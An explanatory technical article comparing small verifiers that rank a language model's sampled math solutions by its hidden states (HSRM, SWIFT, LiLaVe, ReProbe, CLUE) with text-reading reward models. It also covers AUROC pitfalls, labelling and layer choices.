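# Ranking a language model's candidate solutions by its own hidden states, compared with verifiers that read text

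## The task: picking the right answer from several attempts

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each choice is partly random, so the same model can give different answers to the same problem. When a problem has a definite answer, as most math exercises do, a simple way to improve accuracy is to have the model write several complete solutions and then keep one. Researchers call this a form of test-time scaling because it uses extra computation while the model is in use, without changing the model's weights (the numbers set by training).

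The hard part is choosing a solution, because the correct answer is not known at that point. Usually a second language model estimates which solution is right by reading each one as text and giving it a score. A newer alternative is a much smaller scorer that takes as input the internal vectors the first model computed while writing. Below, the generator is the language model that writes the solutions, and a candidate solution, or candidate, is one complete attempt with its reasoning and final answer. A frozen generator is one whose weights do not change while someone trains or uses the scorer.

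### How a transformer produces hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks built as a stack of layers. A lookup table first turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from the vectors at the current position and earlier ones, then a small feed-forward network transforms the result at each position separately. The layer adds the output of both steps to the vector it received and passes the sum to the next layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

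A hidden state is the vector that the generator computes at one layer and one token position. Its length depends on the generator. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which Li and Zhu (2026) use in *HSRM*, a hidden state has 2,048 numbers in the version with 1.7 billion weights and 5,120 in the version with 14 billion. For a 300-token solution, the smaller model computes 300 vectors, or about 614,000 numbers, at each layer.

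A final matrix turns the top layer's vector at the latest position into one number (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The generator draws the next token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the new position through the layers. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the hidden states already computed stay fixed as the text grows. The vector at the end of a solution can carry information about the problem and everything the generator wrote, but it takes experiments to find out whether it carries usable information about correctness.

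### Sampling, best-of-N and the ceiling

The temperature setting controls how random the sampling is. It divides the logits before the softmax, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. At temperature zero the generator always takes the top token, and sampling it eight times would in principle give the same solution eight times. Picking a solution only makes sense if some of the candidates differ. Li and Zhu sample at a temperature of 0.7.

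Sampling N candidates means drawing N complete solutions independently from the same generator for the same problem. Best-of-N scores each one and returns the highest-scoring candidate. Its accuracy is the share of problems on which the returned candidate has the correct final answer. The baseline is single-sample accuracy, the share of individual candidates that are correct, which is what a user gets on average from asking once. Oracle pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of the N candidates is correct. It is the upper limit for any selection method, since the method can only return one of those candidates.

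Suppose a generator writes eight candidates for each of four problems, and 7, 4, 1 and 0 of them are correct. Single-sample accuracy is 12 out of 32, or 37.5%, which is also the average accuracy of choosing among the eight at random. Three of the four problems have at least one correct candidate, so oracle pass@8, the accuracy of a perfect verifier, is 75%. A real verifier should score between the two, though it can do worse than random choice if its scores favour wrong solutions. Most of the possible gain comes from the second and third problems, because the fourth has no correct candidate and a random choice on the first already succeeds seven times in eight.

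The ceiling rises quickly with N. If each candidate is independently correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of N is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 1/8, this is 66% with eight candidates and 99.98% with 64. On average, seven in eight solutions are still wrong, so the larger pool also contains more wrong solutions that might happen to get a high score.

### Verifiers

A verifier is any scorer that estimates whether a candidate is correct. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, notes that many papers call this a reward model. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where the score serves as a reward for training the generator. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) defines a reward model as a function from a prompt and a response to a real number, where a higher number marks a better response to the same prompt. Under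 this definition, scores on different problems need not be comparable. Best-of-N only compares candidates for the same problem, so adding 10 to every score on one problem doesn't change which candidate it picks.

Much later work follows the method in OpenAI's *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The researchers collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and fine-tuned GPT-3 models on it to generate solutions. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. They then trained a second language model, the verifier, to predict these labels from the problem and the solution. The verifier was normally the same size as the generator. At test time the generator wrote 100 solutions to each new problem, and the system returned the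 one the verifier scored highest. With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

In the same experiments, accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to about 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the fall to the growing risk of including wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They guessed that the verifiers often relied on fairly coarse heuristics and did little thorough checking. If so, later attempts to shrink the verifier may be able to keep much of the useful signal.

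These verifiers learn from a yes/no outcome label, which records whether the final answer is correct, regardless of the reasoning. They are called outcome verifiers, or outcome reward models. A process reward model (PRM) scores each reasoning step instead. To train one, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label about 800,000 steps from 75,000 model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Their PRM gives each step a probability of being correct, and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60. Other researchers use the lowest step score, which would be 0.95 here. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, compared several rules for combining step scores and found only marginal effects on the results.

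Step labels locate the mistake in a solution, and they catch solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning, which outcome labels mark as correct. On competition mathematics, Lightman and colleagues found their PRM far better than their outcome verifier at best-of-N, with a gap that widened as N grew. The advantage does not seem to be general. Lee and colleagues trained both kinds under one protocol across 14 domains, including law and other sciences, and found that verifiers that output a score did about equally well with either kind of label. They attribute this partly to noise in the step labels, which another language model had produced, and partly to errors in step scores, which they argue compound as the reasoning gets longer. Outcome labels take much less work to collect, and this result makes them look less like an inferior substitute than they did in 2023.

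Verifiers also differ in their output. A scoring verifier (called "discriminative" in the literature) maps the solution directly to a number. A generative verifier writes a critique of the solution and then a verdict, and its score is the probability of "Yes" at the verdict divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Lee and colleagues averaged this score over 10 or 16 sampled critiques per candidate. The generative verifier with outcome labels was the most reliable of the four types they tested, but it takes a lot of compute because it generates many critiques for each candidate. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) argues for scoring verifiers because they are more efficient. Scoring verifiers can still be large, though. Commonly used PRMs have around 7 billion parameters, which *TrajSelector* (2025) notes is nearly the size of the generator.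 *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) lists 42 approaches to building a verifier.

A text-based verifier is usually a transformer too, so it computes its score from its own hidden states. In the design of Cobbe and colleagues, the part that turned the model's output into a score had only two parameters, a gain and a bias applied to a single logit. Almost all the computation went into producing a second model's hidden states from text that the first model had just processed. A hidden-state verifier doesn't need this second model. The generator has already computed hidden states for the whole candidate by the time it is complete, and if the software saves some of them, a small trained head can turn them into a score without rereading the text. The head that Li and Zhu train has about 2 million parameters. The method requires access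 to the generator's internals, which people who use a model through a commercial interface normally lack. A head trained on one generator's vectors also can't simply be reused with another generator, whose vectors may differ in length and in what the numbers encode. Finally, the method assumes that vectors computed for predicting the next token contain evidence about whether the solution is right.

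### Baselines that need no training

Any trained verifier has to compete with methods that need almost no extra computation. The best known is majority voting, also called self-consistency, which extracts the final answer from each candidate and returns the most common one. In the example with four problems, it succeeds on the first, where seven of the eight candidates are correct, and on the second, unless all four wrong candidates give the same answer. On the third, only one candidate is correct, so the vote fails if any two of the seven wrong ones agree. Majority voting therefore likely solves 50% of the problems, compared with 37.5% for choosing at random.

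Majority voting is a stronger baseline than it sounds. On recent mathematics and science exam questions, with 100 candidates per problem, Lightman and colleagues measured accuracies of 61.3% for majority voting, 63.8% for their outcome verifier and 72.9% for their PRM. Voting can also be combined with a verifier. With 100 candidates, Cobbe and colleagues got their best results by taking a majority vote among only the verifier's top three to five. Voting cannot find a correct answer that is rare among the candidates, and it does not work where answers cannot be matched exactly, as with proofs.

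The second baseline is the average token log-probability. While sampling, the generator computes the probability of every token it writes. Taking the logarithm of each and averaging over the T tokens of a solution gives

score(x, y) = (1/T) · Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)),

where x is the problem and y_t the token at position t. A high score means that the generator found its own wording unsurprising at most steps. Averaging matters, because each logarithm is negative or zero and a plain sum penalises length. A solution of 100 tokens averaging −0.20 sums to −20, and one of 200 tokens averaging −0.15 sums to −30, so the sum prefers the first and the average prefers the second. The obvious weakness is that a common mistake, phrased in the usual way, is unsurprising too.

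### Two AUROCs, and why only one measures picking

Best-of-N accuracy depends on the generator and on N as well as on the verifier, so papers usually also report a measure of ranking quality. The standard measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Ties count as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so a verifier can have a high AUROC even if its scores can't be interpreted as probabilities.

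The definition doesn't specify whether the two examples come from the same problem. Pooled AUROC compares every correct candidate with every incorrect one across all problems. Within-problem AUROC compares only candidates for the same problem, then averages over problems. It excludes problems where all candidates are correct or all are wrong, because they have no pairs to compare.

An easy question might have 7 correct candidates out of 8, and a hard question 1 out of 8. A score that reflects only which question is easy would give 1 to every candidate for the easy question and 0 to every candidate for the hard one. Pooling the two questions gives 8 correct and 8 incorrect candidates, which make 64 pairs of one correct and one incorrect candidate.

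| Correct candidate from | Incorrect candidate from | Pairs | Result | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy question | hard question | 49 | correct one scores higher | 49 |
| easy question | easy question | 7 | tie | 3.5 |
| hard question | hard question | 7 | tie | 3.5 |
| hard question | easy question | 1 | correct one scores lower | 0 |

The credits add up to 56 out of 64, for a pooled AUROC of 0.875, which would look respectable in a paper. Within each question all scores tie, so the within-problem AUROC is 0.5, and using the score to pick the best of 8 is no better than picking at random. A random pick is right seven times in eight on the easy question and one time in eight on the hard one. That averages 50%, the same as asking the generator once.

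*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same example and then measures how much the problem affects real scores. It covers certainty scores, which are closely related to the average log-probability, on five models and three benchmarks in mathematics and science. On average, 99% of the correct–incorrect pairs joined candidates from different questions. This is because, with a fixed number of candidates per question, the number of same-question pairs grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the number of cross-question pairs grows roughly with its square. Pooled AUROC on a benchmark of ordinary size therefore almost entirely measures how well a score separates easy questions from hard ones. One of the scores, the average gap between the logits of the most likely and the twentieth most likely token, had a pooled AUROC of 0.799 but an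 AUROC of 0.583 on pairs from the same question.

The score most similar to the log-probability baseline did worse. It averages the log-probability of the most likely token at each position, whether or not the generator chose that token, and its within-problem AUROC was 0.528, barely above chance. Zhou and colleagues also found that information about difficulty is available early in a solution, while information about correctness is weaker overall but increases near the end. A hidden-state verifier has the same risk, because its input vectors encode both the problem and the attempted solution. Training could easily produce a head that recognises hard problems rather than correct solutions.

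Some related work avoids the issue by comparing only outputs for the same prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward model's accuracy as the share of output pairs for one prompt that it orders correctly, then averages over prompts. Papers that test whether a score predicts correctness have less reason to do this, because a figure pooled across prompts is a fair measure for some purposes, such as deciding which questions to pass to a stronger model.

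Within-problem AUROC counts every pair of one correct and one wrong candidate, while best-of-N accuracy depends only on the candidate ranked first. With eight candidates, four of them correct, a verifier could rank one wrong candidate first, then the four correct ones, then the other three wrong ones. It would get 12 of 16 pairs right, an AUROC of 0.75, but return a wrong answer. Another verifier could rank one correct candidate first, then the four wrong ones, then the other three correct ones. It would get 4 of 16 pairs right, an AUROC of 0.25, but return a correct answer. The two measures tend to move together over many problems, but they can disagree for a given generator and dataset. Li and Zhu report both.

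## Collecting solutions, correctness labels and hidden states

A hidden-state verifier learns from examples that pair the generator's hidden states with a correct or incorrect label. To collect these examples, researchers have the generator write many solutions to problems with known answers, use a program to mark each final answer, and save some of the hidden states from each solution. If they didn't save the hidden states during sampling, they can recover them by running the finished text through the same generator once, since each hidden state depends only on the text up to its position. They have to repeat the whole process for every generator.

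### Sampling the training pool

Li and Zhu train their verifier, HSRM (hidden-state reward model), on a small number of problems with many sampled solutions to each. For GSM8K, they use 500 problems with 64 solutions each. The harder benchmarks are smaller, so they train on 150 problems from MATH-500 (500 competition problems), 150 from OlympiadBench and only 20 from AIME, a competition for strong American school students. They test on the remaining problems in each set, with eight solutions per problem. If solutions to the same problem appeared in both training and test data, the verifier could score well by recognising the problem.

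Other groups spread their samples over more problems. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Wu et al., 2025) trains a verifier called SWIFT on 6,000 problems per dataset, with eight solutions each. The datasets include code comprehension, commonsense and symbolic puzzles as well as mathematics. *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski et al., 2025) describes LiLaVe, which needs only 1,000 problems per dataset and about 5,000 solutions. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva et al., 2026) trains a verifier to score each reasoning step, using three solutions to each of 10,800 mathematics problems.

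| Verifier | Training problems | Solutions per problem | Total solutions | Sampling temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSRM (GSM8K) | 500 | 64 | 32,000 | 0.7 |
| SWIFT (each dataset) | 6,000 | 8 | 48,000 | 1.0 |
| LiLaVe (each dataset) | 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | five values from 0 to 1.0 |
| ReProbe | 10,800 | 3 | about 32,000 | 1.0 |

Sampling each problem many times helps HSRM because its training loss compares every correct solution with every incorrect solution to the same problem, and pushes the correct one's score above the other's. With k correct solutions out of 64, there are k × (64 − k) pairs to compare, which gives 1,024 pairs when half are correct, 63 when only one is wrong, and none when all 64 are right or all are wrong. Li and Zhu leave problems with no pairs out of the loss because they provide no information about which solution to prefer.

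Sampling more solutions recovers many of these problems. If the generator solves a problem 90% of the time, eight independent solutions will all be correct with probability 0.9^8, or 43%, and 64 solutions with probability 0.1%. If it succeeds only 1% of the time, eight solutions will all be wrong in 92% of cases and 64 solutions in 53%. Sampling 64 solutions therefore recovers nearly all the easy problems but only about half of the very hard ones. The AIME pool looks small because Li and Zhu hold back a fifth of each training pool for validation, which leaves 16 AIME problems, and the smallest generator probably never solves some of those.

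SWIFT and LiLaVe train on each solution separately, so a problem whose eight solutions are all correct still supplies eight training examples. But the wrong solutions to compare them with all come from other problems. The scorer can therefore fit these examples by detecting that the problem is easy, which doesn't help it choose between candidates for the same problem.

Li and Zhu measured how the number of training problems affects the verifier, using the Qwen3 generator with 1.7 billion parameters. Training on 25 GSM8K problems already gave a usable ranking, with a within-problem AUROC of 0.612. The verifier's top choice among eight candidates was correct 83.4% of the time. With 500 problems, AUROC rose to 0.716 and accuracy rose 2.8 points to 86.2%. On MATH-500, going from 10 problems to 125 raised AUROC from 0.528 to 0.596 and accuracy from 75.5% to 77.8%, with noisier results in between.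 Ten competition problems are clearly too few, since an AUROC of 0.528 is barely better than chance.

Guo and colleagues found that SWIFT's accuracy was still rising at 6,000 training problems. Ni and colleagues found that both new questions and extra solutions to existing questions improved their verifier, so collecting more solutions can help where good questions with known answers are scarce.

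The variety of the training questions matters as well as their number. Ni and colleagues trained verifiers on two sets of 2,000 questions, one of very similar questions and the other of questions as different from each other as possible. To measure how well each verifier found incorrect steps, they used PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a score flags most of the wrong steps and few of the right ones. The average PR-AUC over eight test datasets was 0.461 with the similar questions and 0.507 with the diverse ones. PR-AUC fell on two of the eight, although Ni and colleagues call the improvement consistent. It dropped from 0.205 to 0.180 on ProofNet, a set of university-level proofs, and from 0.377 to 0.271 on StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

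The temperature used to sample training solutions had little effect on verifier performance when the amount of data was equal. Piotrowski and colleagues trained verifiers on GSM8K solutions sampled from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, at one temperature and tested them on solutions sampled at another. On test solutions sampled at 0.8, the pooled AUROC was 0.785 after training at temperature zero and 0.827 after training at 0.8. They suggest that higher temperatures give more varied examples and more questions with both right and wrong solutions. But the verifier trained at temperature zero also had much less data, because they used one solution per question at that temperature and eight at every other. Among the settings with equal amounts of data, the AUROC ranged only from 0.814 to 0.827.

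The temperature of the test solutions made more difference. A verifier trained at 0.8 had an AUROC of 0.780 on solutions sampled at temperature zero and 0.893 on solutions sampled at 1.1. Very random sampling probably produces cruder mistakes, which are easier to detect. On a set of simple linear equations, however, AUROC mostly fell as the temperature rose. A verifier's AUROC at one temperature is a poor guide to its AUROC at another, so it makes sense to test at the temperature the finished system will use. LiLaVe's training data mixes five temperatures so that the verifier works across a range of them.

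### Labelling the solutions

An outcome label depends on comparing a solution's final answer with a reference answer, which is harder when the generator can write its answer in any form. Li and Zhu first apply fixed rules. Their program looks for a boxed answer, then for phrases such as "the answer is", and if it finds neither, it takes the last number in the solution. It then standardizes the formatting and compares the answer with the reference, allowing a small tolerance for numbers and using algebra software to test whether two expressions are equivalent. If the answers match, the solution counts as correct.

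A language model judges all the other solutions. It receives the problem, the solution and the reference answer, and decides whether the final answer is mathematically equivalent to the reference. This catches correct answers that the rules miss because a unit is attached, a root is written in an unusual way, or several numbers appear near the end of the solution.

Across about 255,000 solutions, the judge changed 7,788 labels (about 3%), 7,650 from incorrect to correct and 138 from correct to incorrect. The imbalance makes sense because two expressions rarely match by accident, but a strict comparison often misses a match. The 138 changes to incorrect are a little odd, since the procedure treats a match under the fixed rules as final. These counts measure how often the judge disagreed with the rules, and the judge's error rate could be higher or lower than 3%.

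Even a 3% error rate can do harm, because the errors fall on the scarcer label, "incorrect". Suppose 95 of a strong generator's 100 solutions are correct and the rules wrongly reject three of those, so that eight are labelled incorrect but only five are wrong. A ranking loss would train the scorer to rank the three rejected solutions below other correct solutions to the same problem that differ only in how they write the answer. If a problem has no truly wrong solutions, its only training pairs contrast one notation with another. A scorer trained on enough of these pairs would learn to prefer standard formatting, and this preference would raise its results on a test set labelled by the same rules.

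Guo and colleagues label solutions using rules alone. For mathematics, they use existing software that treats 6/5 and 1.2 as equal. For code comprehension, a program extracts the answer, parses it as a Python value and compares it with the reference value, so spacing doesn't matter. They also limit each solution to 1,024 tokens. A solution that hits the limit usually has no final answer to extract, so it will tend to be labelled incorrect even if the reasoning was going well, which means the labels partly reflect length.

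Even a perfect comparison doesn't check how the generator reached its answer. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, so an outcome label would mark the solution as correct. Piotrowski and colleagues acknowledge such cases but call them rare. That is plausible for their datasets, where the answer is a number or an expression and few wrong methods produce the right one. It is much less plausible for some of the tasks in SWIFT's training data. HellaSwag, a commonsense test, has four options per question. CoinFlip asks whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips, so a solution with worthless reasoning and a random yes-or-no guess would be right half the time.

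A model can also get the right answer from memory, without sound reasoning. Piotrowski and colleagues think GSM8K has probably leaked into the training data of language models, so they also test on GSM-Symbolic, which generates new questions from GSM8K templates. Best-of-N accuracy can't reveal any of these problems because it uses the same kind of label, so a verifier that prefers lucky or memorised answers gets full credit in the test too.

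Step labels are the usual remedy, and ReProbe is one attempt to get them without paying human annotators. Ni and colleagues had the generator write each step on its own line, then asked a language model to mark every step as correct or incorrect. The judge was either DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, or the generator itself. DeepSeek-R1's verdicts agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample of the mathematics steps that Lightman and colleagues had collected, and on about 90% of 1,000 steps from question answering, planning and proofs.

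Self-labelling worked surprisingly well. With Qwen3-8B as the generator and its hidden states as input, the verifier trained on the generator's own labels had an average PR-AUC of 0.604, against 0.582 for the one trained on DeepSeek-R1's labels. DeepSeek-R1 also labelled the test steps, which should have favoured the second verifier if anything. The order reversed when Ni and colleagues used the scores in beam search, a method that keeps the best few partial solutions after each step and extends them. Average accuracy there was 73.2% with self-labelling and 76.6% with DeepSeek-R1's labels. So neither source is clearly better, and self-labelling avoids the cost of the larger model. (The paper puts the annotation cost at $200 in one place and at more than $2,000 in another.)

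The authors describe the self-labelled version as needing no human labels or verifiable final answers. The claim about final answers needs qualifying, because the judge sees a reference answer in both versions. A program doesn't have to be able to check that answer, but someone must have supplied it. Seeing the reference answer probably explains much of why a generator can judge its own work, since it makes the faulty step easier to find.

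Without reference answers, the options for labeling solutions are weaker. A common automatic method labels each step by sampling several continuations from it and counting how many reach the right answer, but this needs the reference answer and a lot of computation. Researchers could treat the majority answer among the samples as correct, and Ni and colleagues mention self-consistency checks as one source of labels for PRMs. The verifier would then learn to predict the vote, including its mistakes. A proof has no short final answer to vote on, so a person or a model has to read the argument. The easiest option may be to train the verifier on problems with known answers and use it on others, since it needs no reference answer once trained, but this works only if its score transfers to the new problems.

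### Which layers and positions to save

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so it computes 9,600 vectors for a 300-token solution, and most of them are probably redundant. SWIFT uses all of them, plus the initial token vectors from the lookup table. HSRM and LiLaVe use a small selection, and the experiments behind their choices give some idea of where information about correctness is available.

Before designing SWIFT, Guo and colleagues tested each layer of Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 examples from MATH, the full set of competition problems from which MATH-500 comes. They averaged the layer's vectors over all tokens in each solution to get one vector of 4,096 numbers, then reduced it to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Then they fitted a linear discriminant, which finds the single direction that best separates correct from incorrect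 solutions. They trained on four fifths of the examples and tested on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been the test set.

Accuracy was about 80% at every layer. Giving the same verdict every time would be right only a little more than half the time, because the generator solves roughly half of these problems in one attempt. The test uses only linear operations, so a simple weighted sum of the numbers carries most of this signal. Surprisingly, the lowest layers do as well as the highest, even though they have done little processing beyond the words themselves. Part of the 80% may come from the topic and wording of the problem, since this accuracy, like pooled AUROC, covers all problems together.

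Piotrowski and colleagues compared hidden states from five layers of Llama 3.1 8B (the last, second to last, fourth, eighth and sixteenth from the end) at 64 positions, the first 32 and last 32 tokens of a solution. They trained a separate classifier for each of the 320 combinations and measured its pooled AUROC, then repeated this on several sets of mathematics problems. The final tokens gave the best results. Results did not differ consistently between layers, and the sixteenth from the end did about as well as the last.

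The first few tokens also did better than chance, most noticeably on MATH. By then the generator has read the problem but barely begun to solve it. All candidates for one problem share a prompt, and many probably start with the same words, so their first vectors are nearly identical. A signal in those vectors can show that the problem is hard but is little help in identifying the correct candidate. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that difficulty is visible early and correctness late. LiLaVe uses the last 16 tokens at all five layers, scores each of the 80 vectors separately and averages the scores.

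Li and Zhu instead save the vectors at the final token and at each step boundary, which is the token just before a blank line or similar break. They reason that the vector at the end of a step can summarise the step. This selection shortens the input from hundreds of vectors to at most about 100. By default they use only the final layer. When they varied the layer on GSM8K, they found useful information across a broad range of layers for all four sizes of generator, with the best results generally in the upper layers. The final layer was competitive, but a layer just below it was sometimes as good or better. They suggest that the final layer is shaped most directly for predicting the next token, so the layers just below it may retain more about the reasoning.

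The three experiments covered different layers and used different measures, which may be why their results seem to disagree. LiLaVe tested only layers from the upper half of a 32-layer model, so the lack of a difference between them is not evidence about the lower half. HSRM's comparison covers more of the generator and includes within-problem AUROC, which a signal about problem difficulty can't raise. SWIFT's test includes the lower layers but measures accuracy across all problems. The evidence is therefore compatible with most of the upper layers being about equally useful for ranking candidates and the lower ones contributing mainly information about the problem.

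A second experiment by Guo and colleagues supports saving only upper layers. They retrained SWIFT on layers 16, 24, 28 and 32 of Llama 3.1 8B, which cut its parameters to about an eighth. Average best-of-N accuracy over three mathematics datasets was 74.5%, compared with 74.6% using all layers. Individual results ranged from a loss of 2.6 points on MATH to a gain of 1.4 points on GSM8K, both with 64 candidates.

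Li and Zhu also compared the choice of positions with the choice of layers. They trained HSRM on four versions of the same GSM8K data from Qwen3-1.7B:

| Positions saved | Layers saved | Best-of-8 accuracy | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| final token only | last layer | 86.11% | 0.691 |
| every step boundary | last layer | 86.32% | 0.714 |
| final token only | top four layers | 86.28% | 0.715 |
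| every step boundary | top four layers | 86.86% | 0.724 |

The accuracies are too close to distinguish, since the standard deviation between training runs is as high as 1.08 points. Saving more than one vector improves AUROC more clearly, but it hardly matters whether the extra vectors come from earlier steps or from other layers. A single vector at the end of the solution gives most of the performance of several, at least on short grade-school problems.

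Guo and colleagues object to both shortcuts, arguing that one token may miss the context of the reasoning and that it is often unclear where a step begins and ends. SWIFT instead scores every token and learns how much weight to give each one. In the examples they show, the largest positive and negative contributions come from numbers, mathematical symbols, words such as "answer" and "boxed", and the special token that ends the generator's turn. Many of these occur where the generator states its answer, so SWIFT still relies partly on the positions that LiLaVe selects by hand.

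Some commercial services provide logits but not hidden states. Guo and colleagues trained a version of SWIFT on logits alone. Its average accuracy on MATH, over three generators and three values of N, was 52.8%, compared with 57.5% for the version with hidden states. Logits are a usable substitute, but some information is lost because the final matrix has turned the top vector into predictions and the earlier layers are unavailable.

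### Generators that deliberate before answering

Many recent generators write a long deliberation before the answer, trying one approach, abandoning it and starting again. Qwen3 can answer with or without this deliberation. In its thinking mode, it writes the deliberation, a closing marker and then a clean solution for the user. The deliberation can be far longer than the solution, so saving the hidden state at every step boundary can yield mostly vectors from exploratory reasoning.

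Li and Zhu tested whether those vectors help. On MATH-500, they trained one version of HSRM on the step boundaries of the whole text and another on only the boundaries after the closing marker. Using only the final answer section raised within-problem AUROC from 0.672 to 0.884 with Qwen3-4B and from 0.669 to 0.736 with Qwen3-1.7B. The 0.884 is much higher than any of the figures above for ordinary solutions.

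The increase had little effect on the answers the system returned. Best-of-8 accuracy went from 86.33% to 87.00% with the larger generator and from 82.00% to 83.67% with the smaller one. Within-problem AUROC uses only problems with both right and wrong candidates, and a generator this accurate leaves few of those. The reported averages and standard deviations match what three runs on 100 problems would give, so the test was probably small too. The effect has the same direction for both generators, but the exact size of the jump to 0.884 is uncertain.

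Li and Zhu's explanation is that a vector in the middle of a deliberation reflects the reasoning at that moment. The generator may be working through a wrong answer that it later rejects, so a sign of error there is accurate at the time but misleading about the final answer. There may also be a simpler cause, since HSRM averages its vectors over all steps before it produces a score, and the many vectors from a long deliberation could outweigh the few from the answer.

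Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, avoid the mismatch by labelling each part of the deliberation separately. They split the text at blank lines and treat words such as "wait", "double-check" and "alternatively" as the start of a new line of reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracts any answer that each part reaches and compares it with the reference. The researchers merge parts without an answer into the nearest part that has one. They save the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each resulting chunk, and train a small probe to predict from it whether the chunk's answer is correct.

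Suppose a deliberation reaches 12, then 15, then confirms 15, and the correct answer is 15. Zhang and colleagues would label the three chunks incorrect, correct and correct. A single label based on the final answer would mark every vector as correct, including those from the chunk that reached 12. With a label for each chunk, the probe separated correct from incorrect answers fairly well on math problems. On R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, its AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.80 on AIME, but only 0.67 on a set of logic puzzles. These figures pool answers from different problems, so they can't be compared directly with HSRM's 0.884.

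The researchers also trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which does not reason at length. On MATH, this probe did much worse than the reasoning model's probe, even when the reasoning model's probe judged only final answers. The researchers suggest that training on long reasoning may strengthen the information about correctness in the hidden states. HSRM's AUROC of 0.657 for Qwen3-4B without long reasoning is consistent with this.

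Some of this information is available before the generator writes the answer. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to predict the answer's correctness from vectors at earlier paragraphs in the same chunk. On MATH, the probe's accuracy peaked at 79%. It was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through the chunk, 10 points lower halfway and 5 points lower just before the end. The early figures are hard to interpret because most intermediate answers from a strong model are correct, so a probe can do fairly well by always predicting success. A later chunk also often rechecks an answer already in the text, in which case the probe may be judging the old answer instead of predicting a new one.

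Reasoning models often continue after they have found the right answer. Zhang and colleagues used the probe to stop them early, by scoring each intermediate answer and ending generation once a score passed a threshold. This cut generated tokens by up to 24% without reducing accuracy, so the hidden states contained evidence for stopping that the model was not using.

Early stopping compares each score with a fixed threshold, so, unlike in best-of-N, a score of 0.9 has to mean about the same thing on every problem. Zhang and colleagues measured this with expected calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of correct answers. The error was mostly 0.10 or less when they trained and tested the probe on the same dataset. When they trained the probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on GSM8K and tested it on the harder AIME problems, the error rose from 0.10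 to 0.25 and AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.69. When they trained it on MATH instead, AUROC fell only to 0.76, but the calibration error rose to 0.28. A probe like this may still rank answers to AIME problems reasonably well, but a threshold chosen on easier problems could stop the generator at the wrong time.

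## Designing and training the scorer

The scorer turns a solution's saved hidden states into one number. Published designs range from a pair of stored averages to a language model with 600 million parameters. *CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest, which has no trained weights. The table lists it with five trained designs.

| Verifier | Hidden states it uses | Scorer | Output |
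|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | change from start to end of the deliberation, all layers | two stored averages | distance to the average correct solution |
| SWIFT | every token, all layers | a linear reward and a linear gate | gated average over tokens |
| LiLaVe | last 16 tokens, five layers | boosted decision trees | average of 80 predictions |
| HSRM | step boundaries, last layer | 2-layer Transformer, about 2 million parameters | one score |
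| ReProbe | all tokens in a step | small Transformer | one score per step |
| TrajSelector | step boundaries, last layer | language model, 0.6 billion parameters | average over steps |

### Distance to past solutions

CLUE is for generators that deliberate before they answer. It takes the hidden states of every layer at two positions, the marker that opens the deliberation and the marker that closes it, and subtracts the first set from the second. For a generator with L layers and vectors of length D, the difference Δh is an array of L × D numbers. Liang and colleagues computed it for 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions to old AIME and MATH problems, then averaged each group. They call the two averages the success centroid and the failure centroid. The distance from a new solution to a centroid V is

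d(Δh, V) = (1/L) · Σ ‖Δh_l − V_l‖,

where the sum runs over the layers and ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. CLUE labels a solution correct if it is closer to the success centroid than to the failure centroid. To rank candidates, it uses only the distance to the success centroid and prefers the smallest.

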